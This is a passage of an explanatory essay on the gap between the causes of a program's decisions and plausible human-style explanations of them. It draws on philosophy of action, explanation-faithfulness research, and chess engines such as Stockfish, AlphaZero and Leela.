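# The reason for an action and a human-style description of it: why rewarding explanations does not separate the two

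## Reasons, justifications and descriptions of reasons

An explanation of a decision is an account of why a person or a machine chose one thing and not another. It can be true and still leave out what produced the decision. Suppose a bank uses a computer program to assess loan applications, and it rejects a man who already owes a lot of money. It may be true that his debts are a good reason not to lend to him, and that the bank rejects nearly everyone with debts of that size. It may also be true that the program rejected him because of his postcode. In that case, he would have got the loan with the same debts and a different address.

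Only the sentence about the postcode gives the cause. His debts are a justification, a consideration that counts in favour of an action whether or not it helped cause it. The refusal fits a pattern in the bank's record with other debtors, but that pattern may hold only because people with large debts tend to live in postcodes that the program marks down. Still, a loan officer explaining the refusal would probably mention the debts, and most people would accept that. He would be giving a human-style description, which explains an action in the terms a person would use, whatever caused it.

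Developers now train language models (programs that read and produce text) to explain decisions, often by rewarding explanations that look good to an evaluator, which may be a person, another model or a fixed procedure. But the sentence about the debts can look as good as the sentence about the postcode, and often better.

### Three kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. In its example, the fact that a tax on sugary drinks will reduce child obesity favours introducing the tax, and may also be the Chancellor's reason for introducing it. But a corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The reduction in obesity would still favour the tax, but it would not be her reason for introducing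 it.

An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses Othello to argue for a separate category of explanatory reasons. Othello kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. Nothing justifies the killing. His motivating reason, which is what he saw as favouring the killing, is her infidelity, which never happened. The explanatory reason is that he believed it had happened. His jealousy also explains the killing, although he did not weigh it as a consideration. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy prefers a single notion of a reason that can answer several questions. This helps to show why people confuse the questions, because if the Chancellor is honest, "it will reduce obesity" answers all of them.

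For a computer program the useful contrast is between justification and cause. Nobody has to settle whether a loan program sees anything in favour of refusing a loan in order to ask what made it refuse. The operative reason for its decision is the part of the computation that made the difference, so that changing that part would have changed the decision. (Some philosophers use "operative reason" for a person's motivating reason. Applied to a computation, the term sits closer to the explanatory reason.)

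The argument that the reason someone acts for must be a cause of the action comes from Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. He was responding to philosophers who held that reasons are not causes, and that giving someone's reason explains an action just by showing how it made sense. Davidson agreed with them that reasons justify actions, at least from the agent's own point of view.

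A woman vacuums her house early in the morning, knowing that she won't have time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The older encyclopedia entry uses this example for a related point. She may be vacuuming only to save time, or only out of spite. Everything that could be said for vacuuming is the same in both cases, so we can't use justification to determine which reason she acted on. The cases differ only in which reason that was, and Davidson thought that only causation could account for acting because of a reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* puts the argument in terms of many reasons for acting, of which only one is the reason we acted. The argument doesn't need "only one", which is slightly too strong because the woman may vacuum for both reasons at once.

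Some philosophers still reject the conclusion that reasons are causes, and others dispute whether reasons are mental states or facts about the world. These disputes matter less for machines, because nobody doubts that a program's output has causes. But Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting because of it still applies. The loan program may have the man's debts in its memory, and those debts may favour refusing him, but it may refuse him because of something else.

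### Finding what made the difference

Explaining an action by its reason supports claims about what would have happened without that reason. For example, if Othello had not believed Desdemona unfaithful, he would not have killed her. We can only imagine that alternative, but with a program we can change the relevant state and run the rest again.

Most of the programs that matter here are neural networks, which calculate in layers. The input is turned into a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule (such as replacing negative sums with zero) and passes the results on. The last layer's numbers give the decision. The weights come from training rather than from a programmer. Training adjusts them a little at a time so that the network's outputs score better on a large number of examples. An activation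 is the list of numbers that represents the network's internal state at one layer and one point in the input.

The decision is d = f(x), where x is the input and f is the whole calculation. Suppose the early layers compute an intermediate state z = g(x), and the later layers compute d = h(z). An intervention sets z to some other value z′ and lets the later layers run as usual. If h(z′) differs from h(z), then z was operative for d. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the general idea that a cause is something you could change in order to change the effect.

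If z is the entire state of a layer, we learn almost nothing from the test, because everything the later layers receive comes through z. The test is more informative when z is one part of the state and the rest stays fixed. The result also depends on the choice of z′. Replacing the man's postcode with another that the program also marks down will not change the output, even though the postcode was the entire reason for it.

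Say the loan program computes two such parts: z₁, which is 1 if the debts are high, and z₂, which is 1 if the program marks down the postcode. Both are 1 for our man. The table shows the outcome for each setting of z₁ and z₂ under two rules the program might be following.

| z₁ (debts) | z₂ (postcode) | Rule: refuse if z₂ = 1 | Rule: refuse if z₁ = 1 or z₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | refused | refused |
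| 0 | 1 | refused | refused |
| 1 | 0 | loan | refused |
| 0 | 0 | loan | loan |

The test works under the postcode rule, where changing z₂ changes the decision and changing z₁ does not. Under the either-or rule it appears to fail, because changing either state alone still leaves the man without a loan. Tested one at a time, neither state is operative, so the refusal seems to have no reason. This is overdetermination, in which each of two causes is sufficient without the other. The remedy is to test sets of states together. Setting z₁ and z₂ both to 0 produces the loan, so the pair is the smallest operative set.

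Testing every set of states takes a great deal of computation. A collection of k states has 2ᵏ − 1 non-empty subsets, or 1,048,575 for twenty states, and an activation may contain thousands of numbers. Researchers therefore test only the sets that a hypothesis picks out, and if changing one state does not alter a decision, that is weak evidence that the state played no part in it.

Backups weaken it further. Suppose the program checks the debts only when the postcode doesn't count against the applicant. In the actual run, the postcode alone caused the refusal and the debt check did not run. But setting z₂ to 0 triggers the debt check, and the man is still refused the loan. To find the operative reason, the tester has to hold the debt check at its idle value while changing the postcode.

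### Plausibility and faithfulness

Machine learning researchers came across the same distinction when they asked how to score an explanation. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separated descriptive explanations from persuasive ones. By explanation she meant a simple model that stands in for a complicated one, such as a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions. A descriptive explanation matches the complicated model as closely as its form allows. A persuasive explanation is less accurate in order to suit the user. For example, a researcher might grow a tree forty questions deep, then cut it to ten so that a person can follow it.

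Cutting a tree is fairly innocent. Herman's real worry was that people trust and understand a model better when it matches what they already expect. If their expectations are wrong, then at some point an evaluation by users will reward an explanation for resembling the mistake. One of her proposals was to put the user's expectations into the training objective openly, as a penalty:

C_user · Σᵢ (y_user(xᵢ) − ŷ_expl(xᵢ))²

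Here y_user(xᵢ) is what the user expects for input xᵢ, ŷ_expl(xᵢ) is what the explanation predicts, and C_user, a number from 0 to 1, is the user's tendency to trust his own judgement over the explanation. Training that reduces this penalty moves the explanation towards what the user already believed, and C_user determines how strongly. Herman wanted the term to be explicit so that designers could control it. When users simply rate explanations, something like this penalty still applies, but nobody controls C_user.

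The standard terms come from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* calls an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. The paper warns about systems in which developers train an extra component on human explanations so that it can write a textual explanation of each decision. These explanations are post-hoc, meaning that the system produces them after the decision. The training helps make them plausible but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome if a judge relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying text for the model's reasoning.

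Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to measure faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is true of a person who has only the explanation, but one who also has the results of interventions can judge better, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe tests of roughly this kind. In an erasure test, a researcher deletes the words that the explanation marks as most important and checks whether the decision changes. The simplest version has trouble with overdetermined decisions. A film review containing "dull" and "clumsy" may still be classified as negative after either word is deleted, because the other is enough. Such tests assume that each part of the input contributes independently of the others, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing.

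Asking whether explanations are useful does not help either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness, and an imaginary case from Jacovi and Goldberg shows why. A system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system got its answers.

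Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* that even an explanation that counts as faithful can mislead. They discussed programs in which one stage selects some words from a text and a second stage classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the second stage received nothing else. But the first stage could choose the answer itself and signal it through the position of the words, selecting from the beginning of the text for one answer and from the end for the other. A reader would naturally assume that the meaning of the words had mattered. People then supply the human-style description themselves, by attributing an ordinary intention to a mechanism that may have worked quite differently.

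### What it means to reward an explanation

A reward is a number that scores an output. Training adjusts the network's weights so that outputs with higher scores become more likely. The term "reward" does not imply that the network feels pleasure or wants anything.

Developers can score a network's explanations in several ways. They can train the network to produce text similar to explanations that people wrote. Strictly speaking, this is imitation, but it is much like scoring, since the network does well when its words match a person's. They can also ask people to rate the network's explanations, or to pick the better of two, and train on those judgments. Or they can have another language model, called a model judge, score the explanations.

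In each case the evaluator usually has the input x, the decision d and the text of the explanation, but not z. A person who writes an example explanation for the loan refusal doesn't know about the postcode either, so they write what would have been a sensible reason to refuse. Two programs that refuse the same man with the same words get the same score, even if different states made them refuse.

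*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) attributes the persuasiveness of language models' explanations partly to this kind of training. The models learn from an enormous range of human writing and then from human feedback, and both favour text that resembles a person's reasoning. The paper warns that making explanations more plausible may make them less faithful. A plausible explanation can still be faithful, and the loan officer would have been right if the program had used the debts, but the score alone doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful.

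### Credit for a rationale, credit for an explanation

None of this makes plausible explanations worthless. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) asks how much credit they have earned. The paper is about large language models (LLMs) that account for human decisions, not their own, but its distinctions apply to both.

Wang distinguishes between predicting decisions, producing rationales for them and explaining them. A model deserves credit for prediction if it correctly predicts people's choices in new cases, and for producing rationales if readers find its accounts coherent and informative. It deserves credit for explaining a decision only if there is evidence that its account tracks whatever generated or shaped the decision. Success at the first two is not enough to show the third, because a system could be "a successful predictor followed by a persuasive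 narrator".

Wang accepts that rationales can communicate a possible reason, summarise a pattern or help people who label data. Evaluators have sometimes judged models' free-form explanations stronger than those of crowdworkers. Rationales can also suggest hypotheses, which is useful to research as long as someone tests them.

Wang discusses a model that predicts how people choose between gambles and adds the explanation that they dislike losses more than they like equal gains. To show that the model explains these choices, a study would have to vary the reference point from which people count gains and losses, or use gambles on which loss aversion and general risk aversion lead to different choices. It would also have to rule out simpler alternatives, such as a system that is given the choice first and then attaches the textbook term, or one that developers selected because a judge liked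 its rationales. If either system would pass the same evaluation, passing it does not show that a model can explain people's choices.

A pragmatist will object that a rationale which helps someone understand or contest a decision is an explanation for that purpose. Wang accepts this for explanations addressed to users but denies that such a rationale earns the stronger, scientific credit. Even on the pragmatist's own terms, whether a rationale counts as an explanation depends on the purpose. The man who wants to contest his refusal needs to know about the postcode, and a well-written paragraph about his debts will lead him to argue the wrong point.

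The other objection is that people are no better. They often don't know what caused their own judgements, and in well-known experiments they gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered. Wang argues that this calls for more caution, since psychologists treat what people report about their own minds as data to check. It also matters for training, because a language model that learns to explain from human examples is learning from people who can give convincing reasons without knowing what caused their judgements.

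## A chess engine's move and the commentator's account of it

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves. In older, "classical" engines, programmers wrote every rule by hand, so anyone with the code can find out what made the engine choose a move by following the arithmetic, changing a number and running it again. The strongest engines now score positions with neural networks, which are much harder to read. People talk about both kinds of engine in the same way, so a classical engine is a good place to compare what a program did with what people say about it. Researchers have long treated chess as a test case. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, explains that since the mid-1960s they have compared it to the fruit fly, which is simple to work with but can teach biologists about more complicated organisms.

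### How the engine chooses

An engine can rarely look ahead to the end of the game, so it scores unfinished positions using a rule called the evaluation function. The mathematician Claude Shannon set out the classic design in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). His function f(P) gives each side 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, and subtracts Black's total from White's. It then makes small corrections, such as 0.1 for each legal move a side has. The king counts for 200, more than all the other pieces together, so nothing can make up for losing it. A score of +1 means White is ahead by about the value of a pawn.

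The engine combines these scores by minimax. White wants the highest score and Black wants the lowest, so a move by White is worth only what it yields after Black's best reply. If V(p) is the value of position p, then:

V(p) = f(p), if the search stops at p

V(p) = the highest V among the positions one move away, if it is White's turn

V(p) = the lowest V among the positions one move away, if it is Black's turn

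The engine generates every legal move, every reply to each move and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the bottom and passes the values back up.

In an invented example, White can play A or B, and the engine looks one reply ahead. Black has two replies to A, which lead to positions scoring +0.3 and +0.9. Black would choose the lower score, so A is worth +0.3. The two replies to B lead to +1.5 and −2.0, so B is worth −2.0. The engine plays A. B could lead to the highest score, +1.5, but only if Black makes a mistake.

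With 30 legal moves at every turn, two moves by each side lead to 30⁴ = 810,000 final positions. Alpha-beta pruning lets the engine skip most of them. During the search, the engine tracks alpha, the highest score White can already force, and beta, the lowest score Black can already force. It abandons a line as soon as one side would do at least as well by playing something else earlier. If it happens to try the best moves first, it needs to score only 1,799 of the 810,000 positions to get the same value as the full search.

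In the example, the engine searches A first, so alpha is +0.3 when it starts on B. If the first reply to B scores −2.0, B cannot be worth more than −2.0, and the engine skips the other reply.

This saves time but complicates explanation. Suppose Black had a third reply to B, worth +0.1, and the engine tried it first. The engine would drop B immediately, because another move already gives White +0.3, and it would never reach the −2.0 reply. A commentator who saw the −2.0 reply would have a good reason to reject B, but the engine would not have calculated it. That reply would still be a backup, like the loan program's debt check, because if a programmer raised the +0.1 to +1.0, the search would continue, find the −2.0 and reject B anyway.

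Engines also report a principal variation, the line of play in which both sides make the moves that the search scored best. Here that line is A followed by the reply worth +0.3. Chess broadcasts often show it next to the board. It doesn't include B or the reply that makes B a mistake. Many engines can also list the second-best move and what follows it.

### The knight in the centre

Suppose A moves a knight to the middle of the board, and the commentator says that A centralises the knight. This is true, and it is a respectable justification for the move, because a knight in the centre attacks more squares than one at the edge. Suppose also that the evaluation function contains a bonus of 0.1 for a central knight, and that the knight stays in place after either of Black's replies to A. We can change some of the numbers and see what the engine plays.

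| Change | A is worth | B is worth | Engine plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.3 | −2.0 | A |
| Remove the 0.1 bonus | +0.2 | −2.0 | A |
| Raise B's −2.0 to +1.0 | +0.3 | +1.0 | B |
| Raise B's −2.0 to +0.25 | +0.3 | +0.25 | A |
| Raise B's −2.0 to +0.25 and remove the bonus | +0.2 | +0.25 | B |

Removing the bonus doesn't change the engine's move. A programmer would have to replace it with a penalty of more than 2.2 before the engine chose B. Raising B's score from −2.0 to +1.0, however, makes the engine switch. The engine therefore chose A because Black has a reply that shows B to be a mistake. Strictly, the reason was a comparison between the moves, since the engine would also have switched if Black had an even stronger reply to A. For most purposes, though, "B loses two pawns" is a close enough explanation, while "A centralises the knight" is not.

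The commentator's sentence has a stronger basis than the loan officer's remark about debts, because the engine did use the bonus, as part of A's score, while the loan program might not have used debts at all. So even finding a consideration in a computation, and seeing that it favored the result, doesn't show that the result depended on it.

The last two rows show that a small change would have made the commentator right about the cause. If Black's best reply to B had been worth +0.25, the bonus would have decided the move, and the same sentence about the knight would have given the actual reason for it. As with the loan refusals, an evaluator who saw only the position, the move and the sentence would give the sentence the same mark in both cases.

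### Endgame tablebases

When only a few pieces are left, a chess engine can determine the best move exactly from an endgame tablebase, which lists every possible position with certain pieces and gives the result under perfect play. Programmers build a tablebase backwards from the positions that are checkmate. If a player can move to a position that is lost for the opponent, the current position is a win. If every legal move leads to a position that the opponent wins, the current position is a loss. A program applies these two rules repeatedly until it finds no new wins or losses, and the remaining positions are draws. Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, including the kings. Some also store the number of moves to checkmate, so an engine can look up the fastest win.

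If an engine's endgame table lists one move as mate in 180 and every other move as a draw, the entry for the winning move is clearly the engine's operative reason for playing it. If that entry were changed to a draw, the engine would have no reason to prefer the move. The entry also fully justifies the move, since nothing in chess counts for more than winning.

There is often no human-style reason for a chess engine's move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2006) mentions a computer program that disproved a long-standing "theorem" of chess by discovering a guaranteed win of over 200 moves without a capture. A move halfway through such a win may not improve anything that a player could name. A commentator can still say that the king is heading for a better square, and few listeners could contradict him. Some of these moves may have a short explanation that nobody has found yet, while the reason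 for others may be the whole tree of replies, which nobody could take in.

### The program that "thinks" about its queen

Dennett also gave the best-known defence of describing chess programs in human terms. In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) recalls a chess program's designer criticising a rival program by saying "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Bringing the queen out early is usually a mistake, because the opponent can gain time by attacking it. The remark was useful because, as the designer said, one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program represented many things explicitly, but nothing in it meant "I should get my queen out early".

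Dennett had argued since *Intentional Systems* (1971) that we can often explain and predict what a system does by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, which he called taking the intentional stance. In *Brainstorms* he argues against the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that believing something means having a sentence in an inner code in one's head. Dennett imagines a woman called Mary and a robot called Ruth, whose internal processes copy Mary's. A second robot, Sally, has a program equivalent to Ruth's but uses different computations, and her delays and errors may not match Mary's. But if Mary believes something, Dennett thinks that Ruth and Sally believe it too, because ascribing the belief to each of them predicts their behavior equally well.

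On this view, people who ascribe a belief are not claiming to report a computation, so the queen remark can stand even though the code contains no such sentence. The objection to the chess commentator might fail for the same reason. If he says that the engine likes to centralise its knights, and it usually does, it may not matter to his account which number decided move twelve.

A chess program can bring its queen out early without having any rule about queens. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) opens with Dennett's example of such a program, and *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) summarises the mechanism Cummins suggested. The program favours moving its less valuable pieces first, but it also favours aggressive moves. Early in the game the less valuable pieces can rarely make an aggressive move, so the more valuable ones tend to come out instead.

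Fodor was not persuaded, Chandler reports. He accepted that people ascribe beliefs without pointing to any inner state, but denied that such ascriptions explain anything. He compared them to the way people used to call many liquids "water", although H₂O was what quenched their thirst and the others were water only in a loose sense. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Chandler traces this view to Davidson, who had asked what other than causation could connect a reason with an action.

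In his 1988 *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, Dennett noted that Fodor required inner states that both mean something and cause behaviour. He asked what Fodor would say to someone who accepted such states but found them too unlike beliefs to vindicate ordinary talk about beliefs. The question is fair, because the chess engine has such a state. Its −2.0 represents something about the position and causes the choice of A, but it isn't much like anything a player would call a belief.

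His second answer is a theory of when a description is true of something. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, starts with pictures made of 900 black and white dots. Someone could send a picture by listing every dot. If the picture shows five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes less space. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

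Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, or by working out White's best move in his head. The second method would sometimes give the wrong answer, because the program may play badly, but it would save a great deal of work. Dennett thinks this saving would be impossible unless the chess description picked out something real. He says the same of beliefs and desires, which let people predict one another without knowing anything about neurons.

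He also does not accept that these patterns have no causal power. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo because more passers-by will understand it, and changing the sign's meaning will affect the crowd more than changing its lettering. Varying the meaning and watching the result is a kind of intervention.

### Two descriptions that predict equally well

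For an opponent of that chess program, the remark about the queen is nearly ideal. It is short and easy to use, and believing it helps the opponent win more games. The opponent can also use it to predict how the program will respond to a change in the position, such as an open path for the queen on move three. Dennett is right to call a description like this true, and it would be odd to require the opponent to read the code before using it.

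If Cummins's mechanism is right, a programmer who wants to fix the fault should weaken the engine's preference for aggressive moves, and the queen will then stay at home longer. The engine has no rule about early queens for him to delete. In the notation used for the loan program, the commentator's remark helps predict the decision d from the input x, but it doesn't identify the state z that someone would have to change.

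Chandler suggests treating the remark as a tacit desire: the program wants its queen out early, because that part of its behaviour is for bringing the queen out. This fits Cummins's mechanism badly, because whoever designed the program presumably wanted it to attack, and the exposed queen was a side effect. An account based on what the behaviour is for would leave out the habit that made the remark useful.

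Two descriptions can also predict the program's moves almost equally well. Suppose one person says that the program wants its queen out early, and another says that it prefers aggressive moves. They test their descriptions on 1,000 opening positions. In 990 of them, both descriptions predict the same move, and they are right 900 times. In the other ten, a pawn or knight can make the most aggressive move, so the predictions differ. If the second person is right about all ten, the final scores are 90% and 91%. If the test leaves out those ten positions, the scores are identical.

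Dennett discusses this kind of case himself, imagining two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and puts up with many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both make money, and Jones may make more because he can place bets faster. Dennett sees no reason to call only one of their patterns real.

Dennett's harder case concerns a woman called Ella. Jones and Brown attribute different beliefs and desires to her. They agree on most of what she will do, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones doesn't. If she kills herself, Jones can treat it as an exception, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order in a restaurant. Dennett accepts that some interpretations are wrong. But he thinks that two could remain reliable over the long run while disagreeing about crucial cases, and that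 no deeper fact would settle which of them described her real beliefs.

He grants that a close look at the moments before her decision would favour Brown, but replies that anyone who looks that closely is talking about mechanisms and no longer about beliefs. That may be a good reply about beliefs, but it concedes the point about operative reasons, because there the mechanism is what we are asking about. There may be no fact about what the chess program really thinks of its queen, but there is a fact about whether weakening its preference for aggression would stop it from bringing the queen out, and someone can run the program to find out.

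Dennett's striped pictures illustrate the same point. He made one set by printing sharp black and white bars and adding random errors, and another by scattering dots in clusters and repeatedly sharpening the contrast. The two sets look alike, but edges in the second are more often slightly out of place. Dennett says that it can be rational to ignore this difference even if we know which process made the picture. Whether it is rational depends on what the description is for. An opponent can tolerate being wrong in ten positions out of a thousand, but those errors matter to a programmer who has to stop the program from losing its queen in unusual positions.

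### Rationales for people learning chess

A learner may get more from a sentence he can remember than from a page of scores. Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tested whether explanations based on a chess engine could make people better at chess. They aimed to communicate the rationale for a choice, by which they meant a reason in ordinary language that suits the situation without literally exposing how the system works.

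Das and Chernova drew their explanations from Stockfish, a strong engine whose evaluation function was still hand-written at the time. The function combined more than 100 factors, such as mobility, danger to the king and pawns with a clear path to promotion. Their program put the factors on a common scale, sorted them by weight and used templates to turn the top few into sentences. It could also warn a player who proposed a move from the worst third of those available. A second version, RGA+, added three factors and gave them more weight than any from Stockfish: an immediate capture, an immediate check, and checkmate on the next move or soon after.

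They recruited 68 people online who knew the rules of chess, and removed eight who missed a day or won every game. The remaining 60 each joined one of four groups:

- The first practised without help.
- The second saw the best move highlighted.
- The third saw the highlighted move with a rationale from Stockfish's factors.
- The fourth saw the highlighted move with a rationale from RGA+.

Everyone played nine short endgames against Stockfish each day for three days. Players received help only in the middle three games of each day. The researchers measured performance in the other six to test what people had learned rather than how well they followed advice.

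People who received rationales drawn only from Stockfish's factors did not play significantly better than those who practised alone or saw only highlighted moves. People who received the RGA+ rationales won more games and chose better moves than those who practised alone. They also won significantly more games than people who saw only highlighted moves, but did not choose significantly better moves. They did not do significantly better than the group with Stockfish-only rationales on either measure.

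Das and Chernova also asked people whether they thought they had improved. The RGA+ group gave higher ratings than the unaided and highlighting groups on all three days. From the second day, it also gave higher ratings than the Stockfish-only group, which received the other kind of rationale, although the two groups did not differ in how well they played. The paper's text says the Stockfish-only group did not rate its progress significantly higher than the unaided group did, but the table of significance tests shows a difference on the first two days.

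With 60 people in four groups, the study is modest evidence that people can learn from rationales. It wasn't designed to test whether the rationales accurately described why Stockfish chose its moves, and it provides no evidence that they did. The only version that clearly helped included three factors that the researchers added because Stockfish's evaluation function did not explicitly represent them. One was checkmate, which an engine normally finds by searching ahead, so adding it made the rationales reflect a little of what the search does.

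The explanation still left out the rest of the search. Das and Chernova describe the selected factors as those that contributed most to choosing a move over its alternatives, but their published algorithm sorts factors by weight and does not check which would have changed the choice. In the two-move example, a program like this could easily write that A centralises the knight. If a player proposed B, it might warn of an undefended piece, but it would not look through the search for the reply that ruled B out.

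Baier and Kaisers (2020), in *Towards Explainable MCTS*, took their explanations from the search itself. They used Monte-Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and spends more time on moves that have done well so far. Their tools, built for two board games simpler than chess, let a player ask why the program did not recommend a particular move. The answer shows the line the program considered most likely after its own move next to the line it considered most likely after the move the player asked about.

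The tools have to leave out most of the tree, and they summarise the rest using events the developers chose in advance, such as the capture of a piece, so they could miss what decided the engine's move. But a minimax engine could answer the same kind of question from its own search if it kept the lines it rejected. A player who asked why it didn't play B would then see the reply that wins two of White's pawns.

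## What chess and Go networks compute, and what people say they see

If a classical chess engine adds 0.1 to its evaluation for a central knight, it does so because a programmer decided it should. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess and other board games by playing against itself, replaces the hand-written evaluation function with a neural network whose weights nobody wrote. Someone could therefore trace AlphaZero's search to the positions where it ends and find that nobody chose the scores the network gives them.

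McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, describe the network as a function with two outputs:

(p, v) = f(x)

Here x is the position, p gives each move a probability, and v is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A Monte Carlo tree search then uses both. It follows one line of moves after another down from the current position, and at each step it takes the move with the highest total of

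Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached so far through the move, and P is the probability the network assigns to the move. N counts the visits to the position, n counts the visits to the move, and c is a constant. Each line ends at a new position. The network estimates that position's value, which the search uses to update Q for every move along the line. When the search stops, the program plays the move with the most visits.

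Suppose c is 1 and the search has tried move A 100 times, with Q = 0.2 and P = 0.6. A's total is about 0.26. The search has not tried move B, so B's Q is 0. If the network gives B a probability of 0.05, B's total is 0.5 and the search tries it next. With a probability of 0.001, B's total is 0.01 and the search stays with A. B may be a winning sacrifice, but the program could reject it without looking at any reply, and the operative reason would be the network's low probability.

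The program trains by playing against itself. Training moves p towards the share of visits that the search gave each move, and v towards the result of the game. The network therefore learns to predict the result of a search, and it can play strong chess without searching.

### Knowing what a Go bot knows

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan challenged people to know everything that the best Go bot knows about Go. The best public bot at the time was KataGo, which also combines a network with a search. Someone who met the challenge could predict, without running the bot, how it would respond to an unfamiliar strategy, such as copying its moves. They could also write a new program that played just like it without copying its weights.

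Much of the discussion that followed was about the word "know". One sceptic proposed that knowing something means having a fairly accurate model of reality from which the thing is easy to extract. On this definition a trained network knows a lot about Go. But the program that trains the network contains the rules and the winning condition, so it seems to know something too. The sceptic thought the training program was too simple for the word to be useful, just as saying that a sorting program "knows how to sort lists" adds nothing to saying that it sorts them.

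Another objection concerned a bot that had memorised an enormous list of rules of the form "in this situation, move here". A person could read a few of the rules and see how training might produce good ones, but could never read the whole list. Filan doubted that training produces anything quite like this. An endgame tablebase comes close, and its entries fully explain any move that a program looks up there. But they don't help a person understand positions outside the table, and one commenter suspected that Filan was really asking for knowledge in a compressed, easily explained form. Minimax, by contrast, is easy to learn, but a person who understands the method may still not know which move it will choose.

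The most awkward objection was that two bots can differ only in the random numbers that started their training, play equally well and still choose different moves. In that case no principle of Go explains the difference. McGrath and colleagues found a clear example in chess. In the Ruy Lopez, a standard opening, Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. In four training runs from different random starts, AlphaZero's network gave one of these replies a probability of 92.8%, 88.9%, 7.7% and 5.5%. In the last two runs, the other reply got 85.8% and 89.2%. A commentator could use centuries of practice to justify either move, but that would not explain why a particular network gives one a much higher probability.

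### Probes for chess concepts

A more modest project is to check whether a network contains ideas that people already have. McGrath and colleagues defined a chess concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. One such function equals 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others, such as king safety and mobility, come from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation function.

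They took positions from 100,000 games in a database, ran AlphaZero's network on them and recorded the activations at each of its 20 main layers. For each concept and layer they trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts the concept from the activation z:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

For yes-or-no concepts, they turned this sum into a probability. Training the probe changes only w and b, not the network. A penalty on large weights keeps most of them at zero, so the probe relies on only a few of the numbers in z.

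A probe might succeed because the concept is easy to work out from the board, or because the activation contains so many numbers that some combination of them fits. To check, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw input and on a network with random weights. Many concepts were hard to predict from either of these but much easier from the trained network. For many concepts, accuracy stayed low for about the first 32,000 of a million training steps, then rose quickly. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, and nothing in its training rewarded it for resembling a human player.

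This is good evidence that the network's activations contain information about human concepts. It doesn't show that the network uses those concepts to choose moves, and McGrath and colleagues say that methods like theirs show correlation, not causation. Under the loan program's postcode rule, for example, a probe could read the debt state z₁ perfectly even though changing z₁ would never change a decision. A probe for debts might even work on a program that didn't compute them, because large debts are more common in certain postcodes.

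McGrath and colleagues began to test which concepts the network uses by predicting its value output v from a list of concepts. When the list contained only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the fitted weights were close to the piece values in chess books. When it contained Stockfish's broader concepts, the weight on "imbalance", which scores combinations of pieces, was almost zero. Probes could detect imbalance in the early layers but not in the last layer before the outputs, so the network's valuation apparently didn't depend on it directly.

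Even here, the formula's weights are not the network's own. If king safety and mobility tend to rise together, the formula may assign one of them weight that belongs to the other. The fit can also change as the network improves. Probes for Stockfish's measure of threats became more accurate during AlphaZero's training and then less accurate as it grew stronger, so this human concept described a weaker version of AlphaZero better than the strongest one.

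### Interventions on look-ahead

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source program with AlphaZero's basic design. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether its network looks ahead even without search. They studied a 15-layer version that keeps a separate activation for each of the 64 squares. The network's attention heads move information between the squares.

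In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as a move. If the network looks ahead, something about h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move now.

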